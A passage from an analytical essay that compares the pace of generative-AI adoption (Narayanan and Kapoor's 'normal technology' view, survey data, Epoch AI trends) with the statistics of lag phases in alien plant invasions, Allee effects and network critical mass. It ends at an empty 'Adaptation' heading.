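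A stronger reply is that light use tends to become heavier. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of their main tasks they used AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but no task had an adoption rate above 70%. People with more experience of AI used it for more tasks, and those whose jobs included a task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-off effort, which people make for one clear benefit and which then helps them use it in the rest of their work. If so, workers will keep using AI for more of their tasks without any new event to prompt them.

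Appel and colleagues found that businesses that built Claude into their own software handed tasks over to it in 77% of their use, compared with about half of use in the Claude app. This is closer to making AI part of a firm's operations than to trying out a chatbot. However, the figure covers only firms that had already chosen to build with Claude, and it does not measure how much of their work the model does.

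There is a strong case that AI has already taken off in how widely it is used. The case that it has also taken off in how deeply it is used depends on expecting users to learn, which is plausible, but their employers may not reorganise even if they do.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They call AI "normal" because they think it will spread as other powerful technologies have, with effects that take decades. They argue that even if models keep improving quickly, several steps must follow before the improvement changes the economy, and each step has its own speed limit.

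Their essay treats the invention of new methods, the development of products and adoption as separate steps. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written later in 2025, also divides adoption into learning by individual users and changes to organisations and laws. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example for most of these steps.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
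|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Computing costs; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliable performance; know-how that firms never wrote down |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Time to learn and to change habits |
| Adaptation | Firms and laws that change to suit AI | Coordination, regulation, slow institutions |

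Suppose that turning a new capability into a product takes one year, that users need two more to learn it, and that organisations need another twelve to adapt, for a total of fifteen years. If AI companies could release perfect products instantly, they would save one year, whereas halving the adaptation time would save six. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that neither a disappointing model nor a brilliant one should change anyone's mind about their argument.

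Many AI researchers seem to expect a long delay between capability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a survey in which the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to put the machines to work, was 2116. But these forecasts are unstable, since the median for full automation was 2164 in the previous survey and changes in wording can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

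Narayanan and Kapoor cite the same history of electric factories as people who expect a lag. Those people emphasise the surge of the 1920s, while Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the four decades before it and how much owners had to learn about layout, hiring and training through trial and error.

Gradual spread across an economy is compatible with a hidden lag in one industry, such as hospitals, because industries need not change at the same time. If ten industries of equal size each went from no AI to full use in two years, with a new one starting every four years, national use would rise from zero to 100% over 38 years, an average of less than three percentage points a year. An economist with only the national figures would see gradual spread, while managers in most industries would see a long wait and then a sudden takeoff.

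### Why safety-critical uses move slowest

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays in places like hospitals. In earlier work, they collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting, for example, who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Few used more complex methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor found none that used transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

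They think safety is a major reason. A complex model can fail in ways its developers did not think to test for. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and sent doctors many false alarms. The model's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in the test data it could "predict" cases that doctors had already diagnosed.

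The same concern slows learning in self-driving cars. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by using data from their own driving, but a mistake can kill someone, so companies could expand their trials only gradually, and the process took more than two decades. Regulators add further checks, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

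These examples are good evidence that high stakes slow adoption, but they cover a small part of the economy. Much of the work in a hospital or a law office is routine. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves when they explain why a survey found that most American doctors use AI. Many use it for tasks such as transcribing notes, and only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. AI could spread quickly through the routine work of a cautious profession without being used for its most serious decisions.

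### How much the evidence of slow use proves

To support their claim that adoption is slow outside these fields too, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, when a company makes a feature available, from diffusion, when people use it. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day.

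The later release of GPT-5 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. OpenAI gave it a switch that automatically chose a thinking model when a question needed one, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor credit this to product design, the second stage in their scheme. But the delay ended almost at once, without millions of people having to change their habits.

They also dismiss a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. They argue that the early users were curious people responding to publicity, and that a year later the total had only doubled. Their argument covers only ChatGPT's early growth. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, ChatGPT went from 110 million users in January 2024 to 500 million in April 2025.

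Some people who sell AI also think adoption is slow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it "does feel surprisingly slow" given what is possible, according to The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026). Appel and colleagues at Anthropic called the same adoption unprecedented. Both could be right, because Altman was comparing AI's use with its potential, while Appel and colleagues were comparing it with older technologies.

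### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

The most important reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI may remove the obstacles to its own spread. Skilled workers had to work out how to use earlier technologies in each new setting, for example by redesigning factories for the dynamo. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might do some of that work itself. An AI system might, for instance, write the software that connects it to a firm's old records, or train the staff.

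If this happened on a large scale, adoption would begin slowly and then speed up as AI took over more of the reorganising. That would be a real lag, so the reply challenges people who expect steady growth from now on as much as it challenges Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens makes the related argument that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first", but that a gradual beginning does not show that the rest will resemble past technologies.

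Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) recounts that the investment firm Citadel Securities rejected the idea that adoption will accelerate itself. AI may help to build better AI, but people and institutions still take time to change. One answer is that slow firms do not have to change if faster ones replace them. A new company can design its work around AI from the start, as a manufacturer with no old mill could build a single-storey factory. McElheran and colleagues' finding that young firms gained most from early AI is consistent with this. But competition works slowly where customers seldom switch or the law limits entry, and it does little to change a court or a public hospital.

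Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many obstacles lie outside the technology. American air traffic control still runs on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the harm in not replacing it. A better computer system would not by itself produce the money or political agreement needed to replace it. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would leave the outside obstacles in place, but they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens.

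Narayanan and Kapoor's position has shifted in other ways. In the guide, they accepted that instant access to new tools had "probably made diffusion slightly faster". In 2025 they described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, but a year later, in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026), they called AI adoption in that profession "exceptionally rapid".

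They now argue that even rapid adoption need not replace workers. They compare knowledge work to a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result. AI shrinks the middle layer, but the outer layers are hard to automate for reasons that better models alone will not overcome. If the middle takes 60% of an engineer's time and AI reduces it to nothing, the engineer could do at most two and a half times as much work. That would still be a large increase, and whether firms would keep all their engineers depends on how much more software their customers want.

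The original essay emphasized reasons why people would adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor now accept that software engineers adopted it quickly, and they base their argument for gradual change on how adoption affects a job. Software may be a special case, since programmers can test AI's output quickly and already work on computers. If other professions adopt AI at a similar pace, the case for decades of delay will be much weaker.

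They make another exception for misuse. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that an attacker does not need to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Some harms could spread much sooner, even if AI takes decades to change the economy.

### Where the three views part

People who expect a lag think AI's depth of use is growing slowly now and will grow faster later. Those who think AI has already taken off expect depth to follow breadth without another sudden change in the growth rate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a slow rise whose timing varies by industry.

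The disagreement is partly about how common real lags are, and nobody on any side has offered a reliable rate. Supporters of the lag draw on successful technologies, and so do its critics. Epoch AI's trend uses technologies that reached 70% of households, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on electricity, computers and the internet. A forecaster also needs to know how many technologies looked equally promising but stayed rare, and how many spread without any lag.

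They also disagree about what ends a lag. For Brynjolfsson and others who expect a productivity J-curve, it ends when firms' complementary investment begins to produce returns. In the comparisons with the PC and the internet, cheap access matters more, and AI already has it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any one change would be enough, because reliability, regulation and habits hold back different industries. If Korinek's suggestion is right, better AI could loosen several of these constraints at once, and many industries might then take off at around the same time.

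Narayanan and Kapoor are developing their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform real work. They think these capabilities are necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, so a warning might come many years early. Someone who thinks the obstacle is inside firms would instead watch spending on redesign and training. Neither approach has yet predicted an AI takeoff.

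They also disagree about what the AI data measure. In a Census Bureau survey in early 2024, only 5.4% of American firms reported using AI, while Bick and colleagues found later that year that about a quarter of workers used generative AI. Employees can use a chatbot that their employer hasn't adopted, and at the time the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". In November 2025 the bureau widened the question to include any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a rise across that date could come partly from the new wording. Surveys of workers also conflict. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, cites one recent survey that shows use at work falling, and others by Gallup and by Bick and colleagues that show it still rising towards 50%.

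## How common real lags are: the evidence from introduced plants

Plants give a better estimate of how common lags are than technologies do, because botanists have collected and dated alien plants for centuries, while nobody keeps a dated record of every invention people have tried. Researchers have now tested thousands of plant invasions for a lag. As their methods improved, the share found to have one fell steeply, from nearly every weed in 2010 to about one in three in the best current estimate.

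### From the garden to the wild

The ecologist Ingo Kowarik found some of the longest delays in Berlin and the surrounding state of Brandenburg, where he traced the history of foreign trees, shrubs and woody climbers. Between 1780 and 1990, 210 of these species began to spread there on their own. For the 184 species whose start he could date, spread began an average of 147 years after the first planting (Kowarik 1995, *Sind nichteinheimische Pflanzenarten ein Problem für den Naturschutz?*, "Are non-native plant species a problem for nature conservation?").

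That delay ends when a plant first grows wild, which may be long before it spreads fast. Brändle and Brandl (2012), in *The time lag between introduction and escape from cultivation*, reused Kowarik's dates for 53 species and noted that most other researchers measure a lag from the first wild plants to the start of rapid growth. That lag begins at about the point where Kowarik's delay ends. For a technology, the closest equivalent of Kowarik's delay would be the time from the first prototype to the first customer.

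A species may also fail to establish after its first wild plant appears. Kowarik wrote that it might be only a matter of time before the foxglove tree, *Paulownia tomentosa*, spread in Berlin. Before the paper went to print, somebody found one growing by a house wall in Friedrichstrasse, which ended the tree's lag by his definition. Of the 182 species that had begun to spread within Berlin by 1990, 29 had died out again and 97 survived without becoming established. Only 56 had become established, which Kowarik defined as lasting at least 25 years and producing at least two wild generations.

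The dates themselves are rough, as Daehler (2009) points out in *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants*. They come from planting lists and from floras, the books that list an area's wild plants, and decades can pass between one flora and the next. Daehler had a better source in the yearly reports from a valley near Honolulu, where the botanist Harold Lyon began planting hundreds of foreign species in 1919 to find some that could reforest damaged land. Lyon and a colleague reported until 1950 on which species were escaping. Daehler identified 23 species from the site that later became pests. The woody ones began to spread 14 years after planting on average, and the two herbaceous ones after 5. None took longer than 22 years.

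Some of the contrast with Berlin must come from the setting. Plants in Hawaii grow all year, and Lyon planted his next to half-wild vegetation, while seeds from a tree in a city park may have nowhere suitable to land. Daehler's sample also favours short delays, because a plant that first escaped in the 1990s would hardly have had time to become a recognised pest. Regular observation probably explains part of the difference too, since nobody in Brandenburg checked every foreign shrub once a year.

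A study from New Zealand falls between the two. *Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times* (2025) compares the year each ornamental plant first appeared in a nursery catalogue with the year botanists recorded it as naturalised, meaning it could sustain itself in the wild. The average delay was 60 years. Plants that went on to invade natural areas had shorter delays than other naturalised plants, which may be another reason Daehler's pests escaped so quickly.

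All of these averages depend on how long ago the sampled species were introduced. A shrub first planted in 1900 and growing wild by 1990 cannot have had a delay of more than 90 years. As one would expect, Brändle and Brandl found that species introduced to Europe earlier had longer delays. In their data, the peach took 415 years to escape cultivation and the black cherry took 29.

### Looking for a bend in the running total

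The change from slow to fast spread is harder to date than an escape from a garden because there is no single event to record. Researchers have to infer it from herbarium specimens. Aikio, Duncan and Hulme (2010), in *Lag-phases in alien plant invasions*, developed a test for this change. They adjusted the number of specimens of a species from each year for the number of alien plants of all species collected that year, then calculated a running total.

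If a plant stays equally rare and botanists keep finding it at the same rate, the running total of finds rises in a straight line. Once the plant starts to spread, the total should climb faster. Aikio and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to the lag in each record and a growth curve to the years after it, joining them at the year that gave the smallest errors. They used a statistical score that penalises complicated models to check whether this two-part model was better than a single line or curve.

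Nearly all of the 105 New Zealand weeds they tested had a lag. The lag averaged 20 to 30 years and exceeded 40 years in only 4% of the species. In *Lengths and correlates of lag phases in upper-Midwest plant invasions*, Larkin used the same approach on 257 records, each covering one species in one of three regions around Wisconsin and Lake Michigan. He found lags in 197 of the records (77%). They averaged 47 years and ranged from 3 to 140.

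The plants in both studies were selected partly by their outcome. Aikio and colleagues studied weeds, and Larkin took his species from lists of plants that experts considered invasive or potentially invasive. A plant that arrived in Wisconsin in 1890 and never became a problem would probably not be on such a list.

Larkin also repeated the analysis using only the first 50 years of each record, for species that botanists had first collected before 1958. In 43% of cases, a lag that appeared in the full record did not appear in the shortened one. An analyst using the same method in year 50 would have missed those lags, in some cases because they had not ended yet.

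### Why the same specimens gave lower figures

Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens analysed both sets of specimens again and came to very different results:

| | New Zealand | Upper Midwest |
|---|---|---|
| Records tested | 191 | 257 |
| Lags found from running totals | at least 95% | 77% |
| Lags found from yearly counts | 28% | 40% |
| Yearly counts, with empty years treated as missing | 12% | 25% |
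| Average length of lag, from yearly counts | 25 years | 33 years |

They object mainly to the running total. Suppose one lucky trip in 1920 brings in five extra specimens. Those five are counted in the total for 1920 and for every later year, so a single chance event raises all the later points on the chart. Ordinary regression treats each point as independent evidence, which makes the result look far more certain than it is. Economists call this problem spurious regression.

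Hyndman and colleagues also object to the growth curves that Aikio and colleagues fitted. These curves all imply that the number of specimens per year jumps as soon as the lag ends. But the plants only start multiplying faster at that point, so their number hardly changes from one day to the next. The curve that fitted best in about 70% of the New Zealand cases also levels off, which a running total can do only if botanists stop collecting the plant altogether.

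Hyndman and colleagues instead modelled the number of specimens collected each year:

$$n_t \sim \text{Poisson}\left(N_t\, e^{f(t)}\right)$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of specimens of one species in year $t$, and $N_t$ is the number of specimens of all alien plants in that year. The Poisson distribution describes how much a count varies by chance around its average. The term $e^{f(t)}$ is the species' expected share of alien specimens. If that share is 1%, then $f(t)$ is about −4.6, and in a year when botanists collect 300 alien specimens, the model predicts three of this species.

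The function $f(t)$ stays flat until some year and then follows one or more straight lines. When a line rises by 0.07 a year, the plant's share doubles about every ten years. Hyndman and colleagues used a statistical score to choose how many bends to include and where to put them. They counted a plant as having had a lag if the best-scoring version had at least one bend and $f(t)$ rose after the first.

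The role of $N_t$ is easiest to see with two invented plants.

| Decade | All alien specimens | Plant A | A's share | Plant B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 1% | 2 | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | 2 | 1% | 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 200 | 2 | 1% | 2 | 1% |
| 4 | 400 | 4 | 1% | 8 | 2% |
| 5 | 800 | 8 | 1% | 32 | 4% |
| 6 | 1,600 | 16 | 1% | 128 | 8% |

The number of plant A specimens is flat for 30 years and then doubles every decade, but only because botanists collected more of everything. $f(t)$ stays at −4.6 throughout, so the model gives no lag. Plant B's share starts to grow in the fourth decade, so its lag is real.

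Aikio and colleagues and Larkin had also corrected for recording effort, by dividing each year's specimens by the total for all alien plants. But dividing discards information about how much evidence there was. One specimen out of 10 and 40 out of 400 both come to 10%. If a plant's true share is 10%, botanists who collect only 10 alien specimens in a year will miss it by chance more than a third of the time, while those who collect 400 will almost never miss it. The Poisson model gives little weight to years with few specimens.

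The correction also has a weakness, because $N_t$ may not measure collecting effort alone. Larkin found that alien plants made up a growing share of all specimens, native and alien, in the herbaria he studied. If that share grew because aliens were spreading, a plant that spread as fast as the average alien would keep a constant share of the alien specimens, and the model would show no spread.

Comparing aliens with native plants would avoid this. In *Lag times and invasion dynamics of established and emerging weeds*, Osunkoya, Lock and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for some of their measures of how about 100 weeds spread in Queensland, but they estimated lags from running totals by decade. They found lags in about 60% of the weeds, averaging 46 years. They argue that their version of the method detects changes better, but the objection to running totals still applies, so their higher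 figure is not good evidence that lags are more common in Queensland.

Some of the 72% of New Zealand plants with no detected lag may still have had one. Some records contained only 15 specimens spread over many decades, too few to reveal a short lag. Hyndman and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also warn that a plant that spreads very slowly but steadily can falsely appear to have had a lag.

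An estimated lag can be misleading even when a species has many specimens. The sea rocket *Cakile maritima* was already spreading along Australia's south coast during its estimated lag. Australian herbaria hold 603 specimens of it, many more than of most species in these studies, and the estimate shrank by only one year when Hyndman and colleagues ignored the years without specimens. A plant that grows only by the sea can spread a long way along the coast while botanists collect very few specimens. The number of specimens probably did start to rise faster in 1949, when the estimated lag ended, but the plant's geographic spread had begun decades earlier.

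### One invasion in three

The largest study so far, *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* by Robeck, Essl and colleagues, applies the method of Hyndman and colleagues to naturalised plants in nine regions, including Australia, Japan, Madagascar, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Robeck and colleagues started with 12,538 time series, each for one species in one region, tested the 5,711 with at least 15 specimens, and found a lag in 1,998, or 35%. The figure is about a third without lags of less than five years, which they considered too short to matter.

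Lags lasted about 40 years on average, with a median of 34 years and a maximum of 320, for the sycamore. The share of plants with a lag ranged from 24% on New Zealand's North Island to 40% in the United States, close to what Hyndman and colleagues had found in the same two countries. This agreement is encouraging because Robeck and colleagues included any naturalised plant with enough specimens, not only weeds.

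The figure for how many plants had a lag is more reliable than some of the individual lag lengths. Australia's longest lag, 221 years for the South American grass *Nassella trichotoma*, starts from a specimen dated 1770, the year James Cook's expedition first reached the east coast and eighteen years before British settlers arrived. The date may well be a mistake, and a single wrong date followed by a long gap looks the same as a long lag. When the first specimen is collected long after a plant arrives, the lag appears too short, as happened with the same grass in South Africa.

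Robeck and colleagues tested whether some species are naturally slow to spread, which would let forecasters predict a lag from a plant's behaviour elsewhere. Of 1,292 species that had naturalised in more than one region, 12% had a lag in every region, 58% in some regions but not others, and 30% in none. They conclude that for most species a lag depends more on the region than on the plant, and suggest that plants that never lag may be easier to identify in advance.

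But luck alone would produce a similar split. Suppose that every invasion had a 35% chance of a lag, whatever the species:

| | Lag in every region | Lag in some | Lag in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 12% | 58% | 30% |
| Luck alone, two regions | 12% | 46% | 42% |
| Luck alone, three regions | 4% | 68% | 27% |

Judging by the totals, the species in this comparison had naturalised in about 2.7 regions on average, so the observed figures are close to what we would expect if species had no effect on whether a plant lagged. More plants never lag than always lag, mainly because lags occur in fewer than half of cases.

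Predicting lags from a plant's biology has not worked much better. Robeck and colleagues found that annual plants that fertilise themselves were less likely to have a lag, but the traits they tested had little predictive power overall. Larkin expected herbaceous plants, which reproduce sooner, to have shorter lags than woody ones, but found the reverse. In Queensland, Osunkoya and colleagues found that the length of a weed's lag was a poor predictor of how widely it eventually spread.

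### The chance that a rare plant will spread

The 35% is the share of already naturalised plants in which Robeck and colleagues found a lag, not the chance that a plant that is rare today will spread later. They could recognise a lag only if it had ended, so the other 65% include any plants still in a lag when the data stopped in 2013, as well as plants that spread steadily from the start and plants that never spread much. The analysis also left out more than half of the original 12,538 series because they had fewer than 15 specimens, and these must include many of the rarest plants.

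To estimate the chance that a rare plant will spread, one also needs to know how many plants never do. The usual starting point is the "tens rule" in invasion ecology, a rule of thumb that about 10% of introduced species establish themselves in the wild and about 10% of those go on to spread or become pests. That means about one introduced species in a hundred becomes a problem.

The rule is a poor guide to any particular case. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, note that it came from small groups of plants in Great Britain and Australia. They tested its second step with a database of 9,501 established plants and 2,924 invasive (harmful) ones. On average, 17% of the established alien plants in a country were invasive, as were 25% of those on a continent. In the places with the best records, the share ranged from 7.2%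 to 33.8%, and it was higher on islands and in the tropics.

The tens rule fails badly for vertebrates. In *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer (2005) found that about half of the introduced species established themselves and about half of those spread. About one in four therefore completed both steps, while the rule predicts one in a hundred. In *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence for six leading ideas about invasions and found that the tens rule was among the three with weaker support.

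These criticisms suggest that success is more common than the rule implies, but the data are biased toward success. In a study of birds in Hawaii and Britain, the ecologist Daniel Simberloff and co-authors point out that many failed introductions go unreported. If ten finch species escape from cages and nine die out before anyone notices, the records show one introduction and one success.

Failed introductions are better documented for garden plants than for escaped finches, because catalogues and planting lists include species that never spread. Kowarik estimated that people grow about 3,150 foreign woody species in Germany. The 210 that began to spread in Brandenburg are 6.7% of these, and he estimated that about 2% became permanently established. Both percentages are minimums, since some species may have spread only in other parts of the country. Even so, the average lag of 147 years applies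 to only a small minority of the tree and shrub species that people planted.

Suppose a country has 1,000 established alien plant species, that 10% will eventually spread fast, and that 35% of those will do so after a lag. Then 65 species spread at once, 35 spread after a lag, and 900 never spread fast. During the lags, 935 species are still rare, and only 35 of them, or just under 4%, will ever spread fast.

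| Established plants that eventually spread | Chance that a still-rare plant will spread |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 17% | 7% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 26% |

The table is only an illustration. Pfadenhauer and Bradley counted harmful plants, which are not quite the same as fast-spreading ones. The share of spreaders with a lag may also be higher than 35%, because the plants that Robeck and colleagues tested include some that never spread much. But raising that share to 50% would increase the figure in the top row only from about 4% to 5%. The chance depends much more on how many plants spread at all than on how common lags are among those that do.

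The measured success rate of introduced plants also depends on how long they have been present. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, studied 7,866 ornamental plants grown in Hawaii since 1840. Of these, 5.3% had naturalised and 1.8% had become weeds. Among the 815 species that had been there for more than 80 years, the figures were 31% and 11%. A success rate calculated from recent arrivals would therefore have been much too low.

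The effect of waiting is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Schmidt and Drake had introduction dates for only 44% of the species, but these included 375 of the 420 that had naturalised. Plants that escape attract botanists, who then record when they arrived. Many old introductions that stayed in gardens probably have no date and so are missing from the 815 dated species. By comparison, 24% of the 1,395 ornamental plants in the New Zealand catalogues had naturalised by 2020.

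Duncan (2021), in *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations*, studies waiting time more directly with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a plant naturalises in the next year, given that it has not done so yet. Such a model also uses data on plants still confined to gardens, because each year without an escape affects the estimate. Duncan predicted that a growing trade in garden plants would make delays shorter and more alike, and dates from Britain supported this. If the British pattern is general, average delays from the nineteenth century are too long for a plant that goes on sale today. In New Zealand, however, delays have not changed significantly over time.

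A plant may also be rare because it spreads slowly and will keep doing so. Liu, Essl and colleagues (2024), in *Regional invasion history and land use shape the prevalence of non-native species*, combined records of which plants, birds and mammals live at thousands of sites with the date each alien species first appeared in the region. The longer a species had been in a region, the more likely it was to be found at a given site, and for plants and birds the chance was still rising 200 years after they arrived. Spread was fastest in cropland and cities and slower in natural habitats. This looks like gradual change over centuries. However, an average over many species could hide sudden takeoffs in some of them, just as national figures for AI use could hide a takeoff in one industry.

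## What ends a lag, in species and in technologies

A plant's biology is a poor guide to whether it will have a lag, so ecologists have also looked at what changes when a lag ends. Crooks observed that long lags can end because the invader or its environment changes. A species can also take off when neither has changed, once it is numerous enough to breed well or some of its seeds land somewhere better. All of these causes have rough equivalents in technology. Robeck and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which cause ended a particular lag, because several things often change at once.

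### Too few to grow

In the 1930s the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee showed that goldfish survived better when there were more of them in the tank. Biologists now speak of an Allee effect when the members of a population do better as it becomes larger or denser. Sparse insects may fail to find mates, for example, and isolated wind-pollinated plants may catch too little pollen. If the effect is strong enough, there is a minimum number, $A$, below which the population shrinks:

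$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)\left(\frac{N}{A} - 1\right)$$

This is the logistic equation with one more bracket. The new bracket is negative when the population is below $A$, so the population declines towards zero. A population of exactly $A$ stays level, but it declines if it loses one member and grows if it gains one. A population above $A$ grows until it reaches the ceiling, $K$. Proportional growth is fastest halfway between $A$ and $K$, whereas in the ordinary logistic equation it is fastest when the population is smallest.

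Suppose that a plant has a minimum of 50, a ceiling of 1,000 and an $r$ of 0.1 a year:

| Number of plants | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| 40 | −1.9% |
| 50 | 0% |
| 55 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 525 | 45% |

A population of 55 takes about 18 years to reach 100, another five to reach 200 and only two more to reach 400. This lag occurs without any change in the plants or their surroundings. A population of 51 would take 34 years to reach 100, so starting with four fewer plants delays the takeoff by 16 years. A population below 50 cannot recover without outside help, such as new arrivals or a change that lowers this minimum.

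Some of the best field evidence comes from the gypsy moth, which arrived near Boston in 1869. The females cannot fly, and males find them by scent, which works badly over long distances. Vercken, Kramer and colleagues (2011), in *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth*, used catches from the more than 100,000 traps that a government programme sets each year along the edge of the moth's range. They grouped neighbouring traps that had caught males into patches, then checked which patches still had moths a year later. Larger patches survived more often in all 12 of the years they tested, and denser ones in 10, even after they allowed for location. In most places a patch needed an area of between 1 and 100 square kilometres to have an even chance of surviving. Moths at the edge of a patch wander into empty forest and fail to mate, and this affects small patches more because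 a larger share of their area is near the edge.

The moth took about 20 years to spread 500 metres after it arrived, according to *Spotlight on the invasion of a carabid beetle on an oceanic island*. An Allee effect may be part of the reason, but Vercken and colleagues' data show why small colonies die out, not what ended the lag. Some other invaders need so few individuals to reproduce that a shortage probably wouldn't hold them back for decades. Ragweed needed only five plants to reproduce successfully on river banks and 10 to 16 in some other habitats, according to *Factors affecting establishment and population growth of the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia*.

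### Critical mass

A fax machine is useless to its only owner and becomes more useful as other people buy one. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, put telex and data networks in the same class. These goods can have a minimum number of users, much like $A$.

Suppose that 1,000 firms could each buy a fax machine, and that the amount they would pay for each firm they could reach is spread evenly from $1 down to nothing. If the 200 firms that would pay the most own machines, the owner that values contacts least would pay 80 cents for each, so its machine is worth $160 to it. The figure is also $160 if the top 800 firms own machines, because the owner that values contacts least would then pay 20 cents for each.

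At a price of $160, the network could therefore have no members, 200 or 800, but 200 is unstable. With 100 members, the least keen member gets $90 of value from a $160 machine and would not replace it when it broke, so the network shrinks. With 400 members, the next firm would get about $240 of value, so it buys, and the network grows to 800. If the price falls to $90, the tipping point drops from 200 members to 100.

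Economides and Himmelberg (1995), in *Critical Mass and Network Size with Application to the US Fax Market*, show that a network good can have three possible outcomes at each price within a range. Their earlier paper, *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications* (1994), defines critical mass as the smallest network that can last in equilibrium. In the example, critical mass is 500 firms, because no network can survive at a price above $250, and at $250 half the firms join. Many others use the term for the tipping point, which is 200 firms in the example.

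When costs are falling, network effects make demand grow faster than it otherwise would. According to the abstract of *Critical Mass and Network Size*, Economides and Himmelberg used this prediction and data on US fax prices and sales to estimate the strength of the effect. But total sales could also have risen quickly for other reasons.

People, unlike moths, can also choose to keep a minority practice alive. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) report that researchers usually estimate that 20% to 30% of a population must commit to a new social convention to overturn an old one. In their computer simulations, the committed minority never gave up and could move among the majority. It always won eventually under many of the settings they tried, so the useful question was how long it took. Enthusiasts for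 a new product may similarly keep using it for years before it catches on.

A lack of critical mass in this direct sense is unlikely to be holding back generative AI, because a chatbot is useful even if only one person uses it.

### Reaching a better place

A plant may stay rare because people first brought it to a place that barely suits it. Once some of its seeds reach a better climate, it can multiply quickly. The same species can also spread at very different speeds. Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues (2025) report in *The spread of non-native species* that in Australia alone, the house sparrow's range expanded at rates from 6 to more than 100 kilometres a year.

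Robeck and colleagues tested this explanation on 553 of the plant invasions in which they had found a lag, each with at least 15 specimens from the lag and 15 from afterwards. They described the climate at each collection site with eight measures of temperature and rainfall, then compared the average climate during the lag with the average afterwards. They also shuffled each plant's specimens between the two periods 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. In 446 of the invasions (81%), the real shift was larger than chance would explain. On average, 44% of the later specimens came from climates outside the range recorded during the lag, and the later sites were mostly colder.

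Any plant that spreads will reach new climates, whether or not those climates helped it spread. Robeck and colleagues therefore ran the same comparison on 1,849 invasions without a lag, splitting each record at a random date. The climate shifts were significantly smaller in these invasions, which suggests that climate helped to end the lags in the others.

However, a random cut may leave more specimens in the early part of a record than a real lag does. Robeck and colleagues found a smaller shift when they had more specimens from the lag, possibly because more specimens show more of the places where a plant already grew. Some of the difference between plants with and without a lag could therefore come from sample size. Robeck and colleagues say they cannot rule out sampling problems or the possibility that the plants evolved to tolerate new climates.

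South Africa is the clearest exception. Only 6 of the 27 plants tested there shifted climate significantly, although lags were about as common as elsewhere and averaged 43 years. The sample is small, but something other than a new climate probably ended most of those lags.

For a technology, the equivalent is a move from a poor first market to a better one. Medicine is a modest example. American doctors use AI more for routine notes than for diagnosis, so a company that sold only diagnostic tools might conclude that doctors did not want AI. Nobody has records comparable to the herbarium data for inventions moving between markets, so it is hard to say how often such a move ends a lag.

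### Adaptation

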